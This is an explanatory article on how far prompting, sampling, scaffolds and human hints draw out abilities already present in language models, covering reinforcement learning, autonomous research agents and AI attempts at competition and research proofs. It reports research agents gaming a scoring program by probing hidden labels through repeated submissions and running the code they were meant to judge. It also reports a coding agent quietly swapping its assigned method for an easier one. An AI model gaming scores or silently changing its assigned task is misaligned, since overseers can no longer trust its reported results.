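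Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, so its average chance of success per attempt was probably below about 0.023%. After reinforcement learning, it solved all of them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed because the model never produced a correct program and so never received a reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

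The partial credit indicated when the model was getting closer, so the training supplied information that the model didn't have. Sun and colleagues also cite ProRL, an experiment in which unusually long reinforcement learning improved a model's performance on letter puzzles that its base model did badly on. They accept that on easier tasks, or with weaker training methods, reinforcement learning mainly sharpens existing skills. Their own trained models still did badly on problems that needed a completely different approach.

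*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment with an artificial grammar, which let the researchers track each step of the model's reasoning. The base model could do the individual steps and, less reliably, short sequences of them. Reinforcement learning joined these into complete procedures. Whether the base model already contained such a procedure depends partly on what counts as already present, but a prompt that only urged the model to try harder would probably not have assembled it.

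### Changing only how the text is sampled

If reinforcement learning mainly makes likely solutions more likely, a program should be able to do the same without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* tests this with a method called power sampling. A base model gives every possible response x a probability p(x). Power sampling draws responses in proportion to

p(x)^α, with α = 4

so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as likely.

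No program can list every response, so the method revises one repeatedly. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It keeps either the old version or the new one at random, with odds that depend on how probable each is. The program repeats this revision step ten times before moving on to the next block. In total, the model generates about nine times as many tokens as usual.

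A simpler way to favour likely text is to lower the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. This can favour a different opening than power sampling does. Suppose opening A leads to a single response with probability 0.44, and opening B to two responses with probability 0.28 each. With α = 2, low temperature gives A a weight of 0.44² = 0.19 and B a weight of (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.31, so it favours B. Power sampling gives A the same weight but gives B only 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.16, so it favours A, which leads to the most probable response.

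On MATH-500, the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On programming problems, power sampling scored 57.3% and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 53.7%, but that model had trained only on mathematics. Lowering the temperature alone raised the base model's MATH-500 score to 69.0%, achieving about two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning.

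Several papers in 2026 reduced the computation that power sampling needs. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that power sampling changes the text mainly at a few points where the model is uncertain about the next token, so most rewriting elsewhere is wasted. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) also tested a much simpler method, which generates 32 responses and keeps the most probable one. With Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored 65.0% on MATH-500, compared with 70.6% for the original power sampling.

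Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found limits to power sampling in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. When they took the most common answer from several responses, power sampling sometimes lowered accuracy, by up to 18.5 percentage points, even though it made correct responses more likely overall. It concentrated the responses on a few lines of reasoning, and taking the most common answer works best when the responses are varied.

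Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on harder problems. With Qwen3-4B, it raised the MATH-500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On the AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Power sampling therefore seems to match reinforcement learning for some models and fairly easy problems, but not on hard ones.

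### A few words in the right places

Zhang and colleagues also measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning the base model could recover with a fixed opening. On the AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% on a single attempt and the trained model 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2%, recovering about a third of the gain. Wang and colleagues had found that a similar opening brought the larger Qwen3-14B up to the level of its trained version, but they allowed responses almost four times as long, which may partly explain the difference.

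To find the rest of the gain, Zhang and colleagues ran both models side by side. At each step, a program compared each model's most likely token. If they differed, it used the trained model's token. Otherwise, it drew the next token from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.4%.

Most of the substituted tokens in successful solutions were ordinary words, but a few were words like "Wait", which often come before a check. The trained model wrote "Wait" about six times per response, so Zhang and colleagues tried inserting it into the base model's text by a fixed rule. This cut the score from 10.0% to 4.5%, probably because it interrupted reasoning that was going well.

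On these problems, then, reinforcement learning had mostly taught the model which word to choose at particular points. The base model could continue correctly after that word, so much of the ability was already in its weights. But the right word depended on the reasoning so far, so a prompt written in advance can't supply it.

### Was long reasoning ever elicited?

In early 2025, people who followed the field were already arguing about whether prompting had ever elicited long reasoning or whether developers had to train models to produce it.

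The case for training is that Kojima and colleagues' sentence produced something much more limited than long reasoning, which depends on search. The model tries an approach, detects that it fails and avoids similar ones, sometimes for 100,000 tokens. No prompt got earlier models to do this, and adding "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop soon stopped helping. Yet fine-tuning on only about a thousand examples later brought out this behavior. Failing to elicit an ability by prompting is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

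The opposing argument is that "Let's think step by step" raised scores almost immediately, and that this was the core of the skill, whereas no comparable sentence turned the models of the time into good agents. If a model has learned a skill, some prompt should produce at least faint signs of it, and the signs should become clearer in larger models. When nobody can find any, the simplest explanation is that the model lacks the skill.

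The failed "Wait" rule supports the case for training, and so does the difference between a few lines of school arithmetic and a search through many dead ends. Wang and colleagues' results seem to support the other side. With only the short "Okay" opening to start it, the base model Olmo-3-7B reasoned at length. Its responses averaged about 6,700 tokens, and 97% of them contained phrases about checking the work.

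But most of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's training text began the same way. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and suggest that differences in such data may explain this. A recent base model may reason at length because its developers trained it on examples of such reasoning, so its behavior is poor evidence that a better prompt would have made GPT-3 or PaLM do the same in 2022.

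## Short instructions for long autonomous work: from AutoGPT to research agents

A few words can prompt a model to reason at length, so a short instruction might also start hours or days of work in which the model runs programs and responds to the results. Many programmers tried this with GPT-4 in the spring of 2023, with little success. By 2026, agents given similar instructions were doing useful experiments for days. The models had improved a great deal, but the tasks and scaffolds had also changed.

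### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

The developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT on 30 March 2023. According to Fortune (2023), the program connected GPT-4 to LangChain and to Pinecone, a database that served as a memory for earlier results. The user typed in a goal, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 to pursue it.

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a small venture capital firm, wrote BabyAGI at about the same time. Fast Company Middle East reports that he copied his own working day, in which he starts with the first thing on his list, adds tasks as he goes and reorders the list at night. His *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications* (2023) describes the resulting loop:

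1. The program takes the first task on the list and has GPT-4 do it.
2. It stores the result in Pinecone.
3. It asks GPT-4 for new tasks, given that result, that don't overlap with those already on the list.
4. It asks GPT-4 to put the list in order of priority, and starts again.

The prompt for the first step was only a few lines long and included the tasks completed so far and the next one to do. For a goal such as a seven-day meal plan, the first task might be "Research healthy meal plans".

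According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), GPT-4 could usually write a sensible task list but had trouble working through it. It would make a small mistake early on, fail to correct it and get more confused as it continued. The loop had no independent check on the results, since GPT-4 wrote the tasks, did them and chose what came next. A wrong result went into the database and from there into later prompts.

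The reliability formula for repeated attempts also applies to the steps of a single job. If one failure ruins the job, the chance of completing n independent steps is p^n, where p is now the chance of completing each step. Two models with p = 0.95 and p = 0.999 would look similar on a test of single steps, but the first would complete a 50-step job about 8% of the time and the second about 95% of the time. The first model's chance of finishing drops below half at 14 steps, and the second's at nearly 700.

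An agent that corrects its mistakes can do much better. If the model with p = 0.95 repaired nine out of ten of its errors, only 0.5% of steps would leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing 50 steps would rise from 8% to 78%. For GPT-4 in these loops, even 8% may be too high, because an uncorrected mistake made later ones more likely.

### Four attempts at a research paper

Similar problems persisted with the models of 2025. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents take a machine learning project from an idea to a finished paper. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled stages such as planning and evaluation, and Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, did the experiments and the writing. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted by a conference for research by AI systems,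 which took 48 of 254 valid submissions.

The coding agent often replaced the planned method with an easier one. One project was meant to combine two existing methods for planning with a learned model of the world. When the agent ran into time limits after 1% of the training steps, it rewrote the program to use a simpler standard method, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. In another project, it had instructions to search for the latest version of a library but installed an old one. The agents also went on to test hypotheses when their baseline scored 95% below its established level, which made any comparison meaningless.

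People intervened at several points:

- They decided which ideas to pursue, after asking the authors of the papers behind each idea about its quality and feasibility.
- They gave the coding agent further prompts during the experiments.
- They ended most of the failed experiments themselves, although one agent had the job of deciding what to do after a failure.
- They spotted degenerate output in the one successful project, which the evaluating agent had not flagged.
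- They edited the paper with Claude Code in two rounds, the second of which toned down its claims.

On the conference's form, Trehan and Chopra nevertheless rated the experimental design, execution and writing as at least 95% AI. That may be a fair estimate of AI's share of the code and text, but it is weak evidence of who made the important decisions. An agent that can't recognise a hopeless experiment may waste days on one that a person could end in a few seconds.

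Trehan and Chopra responded by adding structure, including a settings file, written logs of each session, and separate stages for writing and running code. They did not run ablations, so we can't tell which changes helped. Because their results cover only four projects, they are more useful for identifying how agents fail than for estimating how often they do.

### One cycle of autoresearch

A narrower task avoids many of these problems. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published *autoresearch* on GitHub in March 2026. The repository has an agent improve the training of a small language model. The agent can change anything in train.py, about 630 lines of code that define and train the model, but it may not change prepare.py, which handles the data and scoring. A person writes plain-language instructions in program.md. To start, the user opens a coding agent such as Claude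 Code or Codex and asks it to read program.md and begin a new experiment.

Each experiment trains the model for exactly five minutes. The score is the number of bits per byte that the model needs to encode text it was not trained on, so lower is better. One change that the agent kept in an early run, as listed by Garry's List, was to halve the batch, the amount of text that the model processes before each update of its weights. A cycle that tests this change goes as follows:

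1. The agent reads the current train.py and the results so far.
2. It reduces the batch from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, so that more updates fit into five minutes.
3. It saves the new version in Git, a program that keeps a history of every change.
4. It trains the model and sends the output to a file, so that the output doesn't fill the agent's context window.
5. It reads the score and writes it in a table of results.
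6. The score has improved, so it keeps the change. Otherwise it would have restored the previous version.

It then chooses another change. If the program crashes, the agent tries to fix it a few times and then moves on.

program.md states the task, sets out this procedure and demands effort. Its most quoted passage, headed "NEVER STOP" and reproduced by Verdent, forbids the agent to ask whether to continue, since the human might be asleep. The file also tells the agent to prefer simple code and to reject a tiny improvement that adds a lot of complexity. A version for Apple computers, also titled *autoresearch*, adds hints about the answer, such as that a model with four layers usually beats one with eight on that hardware.

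In the run that included the smaller batch, the agent did 83 experiments and kept 15 changes. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes a longer run in which the agent did 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, they made training a larger model 11% faster. *Auto-research* (adlrocha) reports that the "time to GPT-2" fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. nanochat's *Leaderboard* defines this as the time eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that outperforms GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on 22 tests. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, reported a 19% improvement in one of the company's models after 37 experiments overnight.

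Most experiments fail, even in successful runs. Only about 3% of the 700 led to an improvement, and VentureBeat describes another user's run in which 26 of 35 experiments failed or crashed. Failures at that rate would make a chain like BabyAGI's fail. In autoresearch, a failed experiment takes about five minutes and leaves no changes behind, because the agent restores the last good version. The p^n formula therefore doesn't apply to the experiments, though the agent still has to carry out the loop itself correctly each time.

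The rule for keeping changes will also let through some that were only lucky if an agent tries hundreds and tests each one once, because scores vary a little from run to run. A later run failed to reproduce one of the 15 kept changes, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. The speedup on the larger model is better evidence, because the agent did not use that model to choose the changes.

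Critics objected that the method was little more than AutoML, which laboratories had used for years to search automatically for better models and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, since a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. The difference is real, but the speedup doesn't show how much it contributed. Measuring that would require running an older search method on the same code with the same computing budget.

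### How much structure helps

Karpathy deliberately kept program.md basic and expected users to improve it. Researchers at Anthropic have some evidence on what to add and what to leave out. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when the only available labels come from a weaker one. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered",

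(score of the method − score of the weak model) / (score with correct labels − score of the weak model)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong one would score 80% when trained on correct labels, a method that reaches 75% recovers 0.75 of the gap. Both models in the experiment were small, with about 0.5 billion weights in the weak one and 4 billion in the strong one, and the task was to predict which of two chat responses people prefer.

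Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The agents had two advantages, since they could invent new methods and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. With unlimited submissions, an agent can fit its method to the test. The best method carried over to mathematics and programming problems, and a second carried over only to mathematics. When the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

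The agents worked best with a small amount of direction. Wen and colleagues gave nine agents different, deliberately vague research directions and gave none to nine others. The agents with directions improved faster and ended with a higher score. Without directions, most agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having a model train on its own predictions. Much of the benefit probably came from variety, since nine agents trying the same thing are much less useful than nine independent attempts. The directions also contained some human knowledge about where to look.

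More detailed guidance made the results worse. In one version, the agents had to follow fixed steps: propose an idea, plan it, write the code, run a quick test, train in full and analyse the result. They did worse than agents with no fixed steps, because the steps led them to train in full before checking whether an idea's main assumption was true. Agents without fixed steps tended to run a small experiment first. In another version, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. The results were much worse, since the ideas clustered around a few approaches and many that sounded good did not work.

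Wen and colleagues drew these last two findings from their development logs and did not confirm them at full scale. The findings fit the earlier observation that detailed prompts can get in the way of capable models, but they seem to conflict with the experience of Trehan and Chopra, who kept adding structure. This could be because Claude Opus 4.6 is a later model than any in those four attempts, or because its agents had a numerical score to guide them. Some of the added structure, such as written logs and fixed settings, also helps an agent remember what it has done without dictating what it should try next.

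Agents can also cheat to raise a numerical score. The scoring program kept the correct labels hidden, but an agent could infer a label by changing its prediction for one example, submitting again and seeing whether the score rose. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of. On the programming problems, they ran the code they were supposed to judge, so they needed neither the weak model nor the strong one. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix.

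### The same instructions for 18 models

These projects differ in several ways at once, so they can't show how much depends on the model. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) comes closer by giving 18 models the same task and written instructions across 153 autonomous runs.

The task came from a public contest to train a small GPT model (124 million weights) to a fixed level of accuracy in as few training steps as possible. Agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. Each run had eight H200 GPUs and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days.

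The instructions again included a file, program.md, which explained what the agent could change and what counted as a record. The agent also received a short prompt to follow the file, to "never stop, never ask for input", and to keep beating its best result. The scaffold repeated this prompt when an agent got stuck. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times with random seeds it could not alter, and the average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. This rule is much stricter than keeping a change after one good run.

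Claude Fable 5 did best, with 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting program and the human record. Claude Opus 5 was second with 53.6%, while GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 closed about 8% and 7%. Several models shared a scaffold, but not all did, as this selection of the results shows.

| Scaffold | Model | Fewest steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps overall | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
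| Claude Code | Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| Claude Code | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 1.1 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |
| Kimi Code | Kimi K3 | 3,135 | 2,974 | 5.1 |
| Kimi Code | Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 1.6 |
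| Prime Agent | Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |

The overall results exaggerate the differences, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one beyond a day. The 24-hour figures are fairer. Even then, two runs of the same model in the same scaffold typically ended about 54 steps apart, so Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point could be chance.

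Within Claude Code, Opus 5 was 135 steps ahead of Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 was 195 steps ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Within Kimi Code, K3 was 105 steps ahead of K2.7. Moving Kimi K3 from Kimi Code to Prime Agent, Prime Intellect's own scaffold, changed its 24-hour result by only 10 steps. These comparisons suggest that most of the spread is due to the models. But only one model in the published ranking appears with two scaffolds, and Claude Code may suit Anthropic's models better than DeepSeek's.

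The stronger models tested their ideas more thoroughly. Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the runs at an equal number of experiments or an equal amount of generated text, and almost every model found the same kinds of improvement. But the stronger models repeated borderline tests, removed parts that no longer helped, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. The weaker models often abandoned a good idea after a single test or because of their own programming errors. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique through its own bugs.

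In the best runs, the agent also questioned the prompt. The prompt's estimate of the random variation between runs was slightly too high. The agent measured the variation itself in 62 of about 100 runs, and these were concentrated near the top of the ranking. In 42, it also discovered that repeating a run with the same seed gives a slightly different result, which Prime Intellect had deliberately left out of the prompt. Since this variation is smaller than the variation between seeds, comparing two programs on the same seed can reveal improvements that an ordinary test would miss.

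None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The agents knew that a better program existed, which is useful information. The improvements they found resembled published ones, so they may have been recalling and combining techniques from their training data. Doing that would still require the careful testing that the weaker models failed to do.

These results support a limited conclusion about GPT-4 in 2023. If an instruction to keep working towards a goal fails with one model and succeeds with a later one, the instruction can't have made the difference. Understanding AI credits reinforcement learning with making models good enough to act as agents, and the gaps between successive models in Prime Intellect's runs fit that explanation. But the later agents also had better tools and a task with a reliable score, where bad steps were easy to undo. BabyAGI had to plan a week's meals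 with no feedback on whether the plan was good. To separate these causes, one could run GPT-4 in Karpathy's loop, or a 2026 model in Nakajima's.

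## Hints and human steering in competition and research problems

An agent in Karpathy's loop gets a score after every experiment, so nobody has to tell it whether an idea was good. A model writing a proof gets no such score. Instead, people often suggest a method, point out a mistake or choose the best of several attempts. In three cases from 2025 and 2026, the record is detailed enough to separate some of this help from the model's own work.

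### A pipeline for olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, sets six problems worth seven points each and requires full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, gave that year's problems to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only days after their release, so the model could not have trained on them. It had no web search and could not run code. Their pipeline had six steps:

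1. The model writes a draft. The prompt puts rigour above a correct final answer and asks for partial results rather than a guess.
2. The model reviews its draft and tries to improve it.
3. A new prompt has the model act as a grader that looks for problems but doesn't fix them. It classes each one as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be true but the argument is incomplete.
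4. An optional review removes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. The model revises the solution using the remaining complaints, and the process returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious problems.

Step 2, which asks Gemini 2.5 Pro to review its draft, helps partly because it gives the model up to 32,768 more tokens of reasoning. That is the limit for a single response, and the model nearly always reached it while writing the draft.

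The five checks in step 6 guard against the grader missing an error. If the model missed a certain error 20% of the time and its checks were independent, all five would miss it about once in 3,000 tries (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). Checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent, so the error would probably get through more often than that.

The pipeline solved five of the six problems, and Huang and Yang put its score at about 85.7%, or 36 of the 42 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.6% on the same IMO in *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on contest problems as soon as they come out, even when the best of 32 answers was counted. Huang and Yang later got the same 85.7% using their pipeline with Grok-4 and GPT-5, whose best-of-32 scores were 21.4% and 38.1%.

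This comparison doesn't hold computation equal, since Huang and Yang ran the pipeline repeatedly until it produced a solution. A test on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition, a contest for university students, is better evidence. It took place after they published their code, and the MathArena team ran the code instead of Huang and Yang. Gemini scored 57.7% alone, which would have placed it 92nd among 434 human participants, and 94.5% with the pipeline, which would have placed it 3rd.

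The prompts contain nothing specific to any particular problem, so the mathematics in the solutions came from the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, took a similar view of Deep Think, a Google system that also did well at the IMO. It argued that models available months earlier already had much of the latent ability needed for problems of this kind, and that Deep Think made use of it.

Even with the procedure, all three models failed Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a grid in a certain way. Gemini found the obvious arrangement of 4,048 tiles and tried to prove that fewer would not work, but its proof relied on a false claim about where a tile can lie. Further rounds of checking did not lead it to a better arrangement.

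### Two hints, and what happened without them

In the first version of the paper, two of the five solutions came from prompts that contained hints. The prompt for Problem 1 suggested mathematical induction, and the prompt for Problem 2 suggested analytic geometry, which uses coordinates to turn a geometry problem into algebra.

Problem 1 shows how much the model must still work out after such a hint. It concerns a triangle of dots with n dots along each side, where n is at least 3, and n different lines that together pass through every dot. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle. The task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny.

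A proof by induction establishes the smallest case and then shows that each larger case follows from the one before. Here, the triangle has 3n − 3 dots on its boundary. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n, which is too few when n is greater than 3. At least one line must therefore run along a side. Removing it leaves a triangle with n − 1 dots along each side, covered by n − 1 lines, with the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this leads down to n = 3, where a short check shows that the number of sunny lines can be 0, 1 or 3.

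The hint "Try induction" suggests the form of this argument but not the count of boundary dots that makes it work. Huang and Yang argued that their hints gave no insight into the particular problems and only narrowed the search, since a larger system would try such standard methods anyway. The objection is that a person had matched the right method to each problem, while a model without the hint might spend most of its attempts on methods that fail. A reader also can't tell whether the person chose induction by studying the problem or by consulting a known solution.

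Huang and Yang then deleted the hints and left the code unchanged. Gemini still solved both problems but needed more attempts, and Grok-4 and GPT-5 later solved all five without hints. This ablation showed that the hints weren't necessary. In pass@k terms, they raised a per-attempt chance of success that was already above zero. Huang and Yang don't report how many more attempts Gemini needed, so we can't tell how much the hints helped.

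### Tutoring o1 through programming problems

Hosain and Morol (2025), in *Can Multi-turn Self-refined Single Agent LMs with Retrieval Solve Hard Coding Problems?*, tested models on 254 problems from the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. When prompted to reason step by step, OpenAI's o1 solved 19.1% of the problems on a single attempt. Their best automated method raised this to 42.2%.

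That method combined self-reflection and retrieval. In self-reflection, o1 received its program's results on a set of tests and tried again. In retrieval, a program found two similar contest problems and put them in the prompt with their solutions. Reflection alone gave 25.4% and retrieval alone 29.0%. Almost all of the benefit of retrieval disappeared when the prompt included the similar problems without their solutions. So even without a person involved, much of the gain came from human knowledge of other problems.

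Hosain and Morol then took 18 problems that GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1 had all failed with every automated method. A human tutor could talk to the model as much as they liked, while the model had three chances to write a program. With this help, o1 solved 17 of the 18.

The instructions to the tutors set limits on what they could say.

| Tutors could | Tutors could not |
|---|---|
| Name general concepts or data structures that might be useful | Give the correct algorithm |
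| Work through a sample input and output with the model | Point to the exact lines that were wrong |
| Say briefly and in general terms where the code went wrong | Explain the problem or the model's misunderstanding of it |

In the one conversation the paper prints, the problem is to determine whether the damaged cells of a floor two cells wide can be filled with 1 × 2 pieces in exactly one way, in several ways or not at all. After o1's first program failed, the tutor told it that the code had several bugs and suggested going through a sample case together. The sample floor had two rows of seven cells, all damaged except the third and fifth in the bottom row.

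The fourth cell in the bottom row has an undamaged cell on either side, so its piece must also cover the cell above it. That leaves five damaged cells to the left and five to the right, and two-cell pieces can't cover an odd number of cells. o1 correctly answered that it couldn't be done, though its explanation was vague. The tutor told o1 it was right this time and asked it to write the program again, and the new program passed.

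Nothing in this exchange reveals the idea behind the solution. Someone who had never solved the problem could have reported that the code was wrong and picked a sample case, whose expected output comes with the problem. But the paper prints only the beginning of each program, and these beginnings do essentially the same thing, so it is hard to tell what o1 learned from the conversation.

The rules also allowed much stronger help. A tutor could name the data structure a problem needs, and recognising it can be most of the work in contest programming. To name it reliably, a tutor must know the solution or be able to find it. The tutors had ratings above 2500 on Codeforces, a site that ranks competitive programmers, which puts them among the best in the world. Hosain and Morol acknowledge that the result would depend heavily on the tutor's problem-solving skill, which would matter little if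 the tutors had only told the model to check its work.

o1 still contributed something, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o solved none of the 18 problems with the same kind of help. But the study didn't test feedback from a tutor who knows nothing, such as a program that answers every failure with "There are bugs. Work through the sample by hand, then try again." If o1 had solved most of the problems with that feedback, the case for latent ability would be strong. o1's success on 17 of the 18 problems shows that it could use good advice from experts, but only one conversation was published, so we can't tell how much of the solution the advice contained in the other cases.

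### OpenAI's first attempts at First Proof

Contest problems have already been solved before the contest begins, and someone may have published something similar. A group of mathematicians tried to avoid this with *First Proof* (2026), a set of ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published. They wanted to know whether AI systems could solve research problems "on their own, without an expert in the loop". They released the problems in February, gave the public about a week to attempt them, and asked participants to share complete transcripts.

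OpenAI used a model that it was still training. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision", which took several forms:

- Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts.
- After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.
- They passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style.
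- For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts themselves.

OpenAI originally thought that six of its ten proofs were probably right. By 20 February, after commentary from the organisers and others, it had withdrawn its claim for problem 2. It now believed that at least five proofs, those for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, had a high chance of being correct, while several others were still under review.

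The suggestion to retry a strategy is the most important of these interventions. Choosing which line of attack to retry serves roughly the same purpose as the score in Karpathy's loop, but here people who knew a lot of mathematics made the choice. Although they didn't have the organisers' solutions, they may have recognised a correct step that the model would otherwise have abandoned.

The effect of this help is harder to measure because the model was still being trained during the sprint. The OpenAI researcher James Lee says the model could already solve problems 9 and 10 when the sprint began and solved at least three more as training went on, including problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4. An attempt that succeeded after a human suggestion may therefore have succeeded because the weights had changed.

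OpenAI later added an appendix to its proofs with prompt patterns meant to simulate the manual help. This was the right kind of experiment, because fixed prompts don't rely on a mathematician to recognise promising ideas. But The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that OpenAI had tried the automated version on only one of the proofs and had not kept clear records of the original transcripts. One success can't show that the patterns replace human help in general, and nobody else can check what that help was without the transcripts.

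The prompts in *Takeaways from the First-Proof Trenches* were much easier to classify. Armstrong, Kempe and Munos believed they had used AI to solve two of the problems, subject to further checking. When the model was stuck, they asked it to brainstorm and to plan how several agents could explore different paths. When it produced a supposed proof, often too early, they told it to "audit it ruthlessly". Both prompts would suit any problem, and a program could send them, since it could tell from the model's output whether it contains a supposed proof. The team found that models could often detect errors in proofs of problems they could not solve.

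During one run, the model also found a recent online write-up claiming to prove something suspiciously close to what it needed. The team suspected that the write-up came from another participant, and then told the model not to use references from 2026.

Other entries also involved people. A news report quoted alongside Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes several as apparently the product of weeklong dialogues, although First Proof's rules disallowed human mathematical input. Following a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists such "human scaffolding" among the general weaknesses of evidence from AI proofs. When skilled users don't publish their prompts, readers can't tell how much human insight guided the search.

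### Taking people out of the run

According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers of First Proof had found it hard in some cases to separate the AI's work from that of mathematicians "guiding or coaxing" it. In the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they ran every system themselves instead of relying on participants' accounts. Each system received ten new problems at once and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no further interaction. At least two expert referees judged each proof without knowing which system had written it.

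OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and used the same prompt for all ten problems, asking for a rigorous proof with careful citations and telling the model to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved". The prompt contained no mathematics beyond the question itself. Three academic teams entered scaffolds, which could run models many times but only without human help.

On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed, meaning that the referees found its proof essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, gives the highest score for a single system as six, while Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives it as "six or seven". Before the test, the problems' contributors had tried several public models for up to 30 minutes per query, and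 none had solved any of the ten.

These results are much better evidence of what a model can do alone than the February attempts, but human ideas can still enter through the training data or the question. Problem 2, contributed by Richard Schwartz, asked for a proof about a variant of the paper Möbius band, a strip with a half twist. Schwartz had recently published a solution to the original problem, which had been open for almost 50 years. He predicted that a good graduate student who knew his solution could solve the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof, and one followed parts of the proof line by line, including the labels, without citing it.

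The question also stated the answer by asking for a proof that a certain smallest value is √3. Problem 1, by contrast, asked whether a structure exists. It does, but the Princeton team's system, Momus, tried to prove that it doesn't. Wording that question as "Prove that there is" would have prevented this mistake.

In October, First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third round, again with no human input. The scaffold ProofCouncil, developed mainly at ETH Zürich, solved nine of ten problems for $1,888. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI entered without a scaffold, solved seven for $36. In the second round, ProofCouncil had solved seven and OpenAI's earlier entry, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, had solved five. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds into a single success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed.

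A scaffold doesn't always help. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra as a base model for both ProofCouncil and another academic system, MerLean. But MerLean solved four problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), while Astra alone solved seven. Each system was run once, so some of that gap could be luck.

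### Could someone have written the hint without the solution?

These cases suggest that a hint counts as elicitation if someone could have written it without knowing the solution, because such a hint can't have given the model the solution. A hint that only someone who knew the solution could write may have given the model part of it.

| Help | Could someone write it without the solution? |
|---|---|
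| "Check this proof for gaps" | Yes, and it suits any proof |
| "Work through the sample case" | Yes, because the sample comes with the problem |
| "Try induction" | Yes, but they might have to try other methods too |
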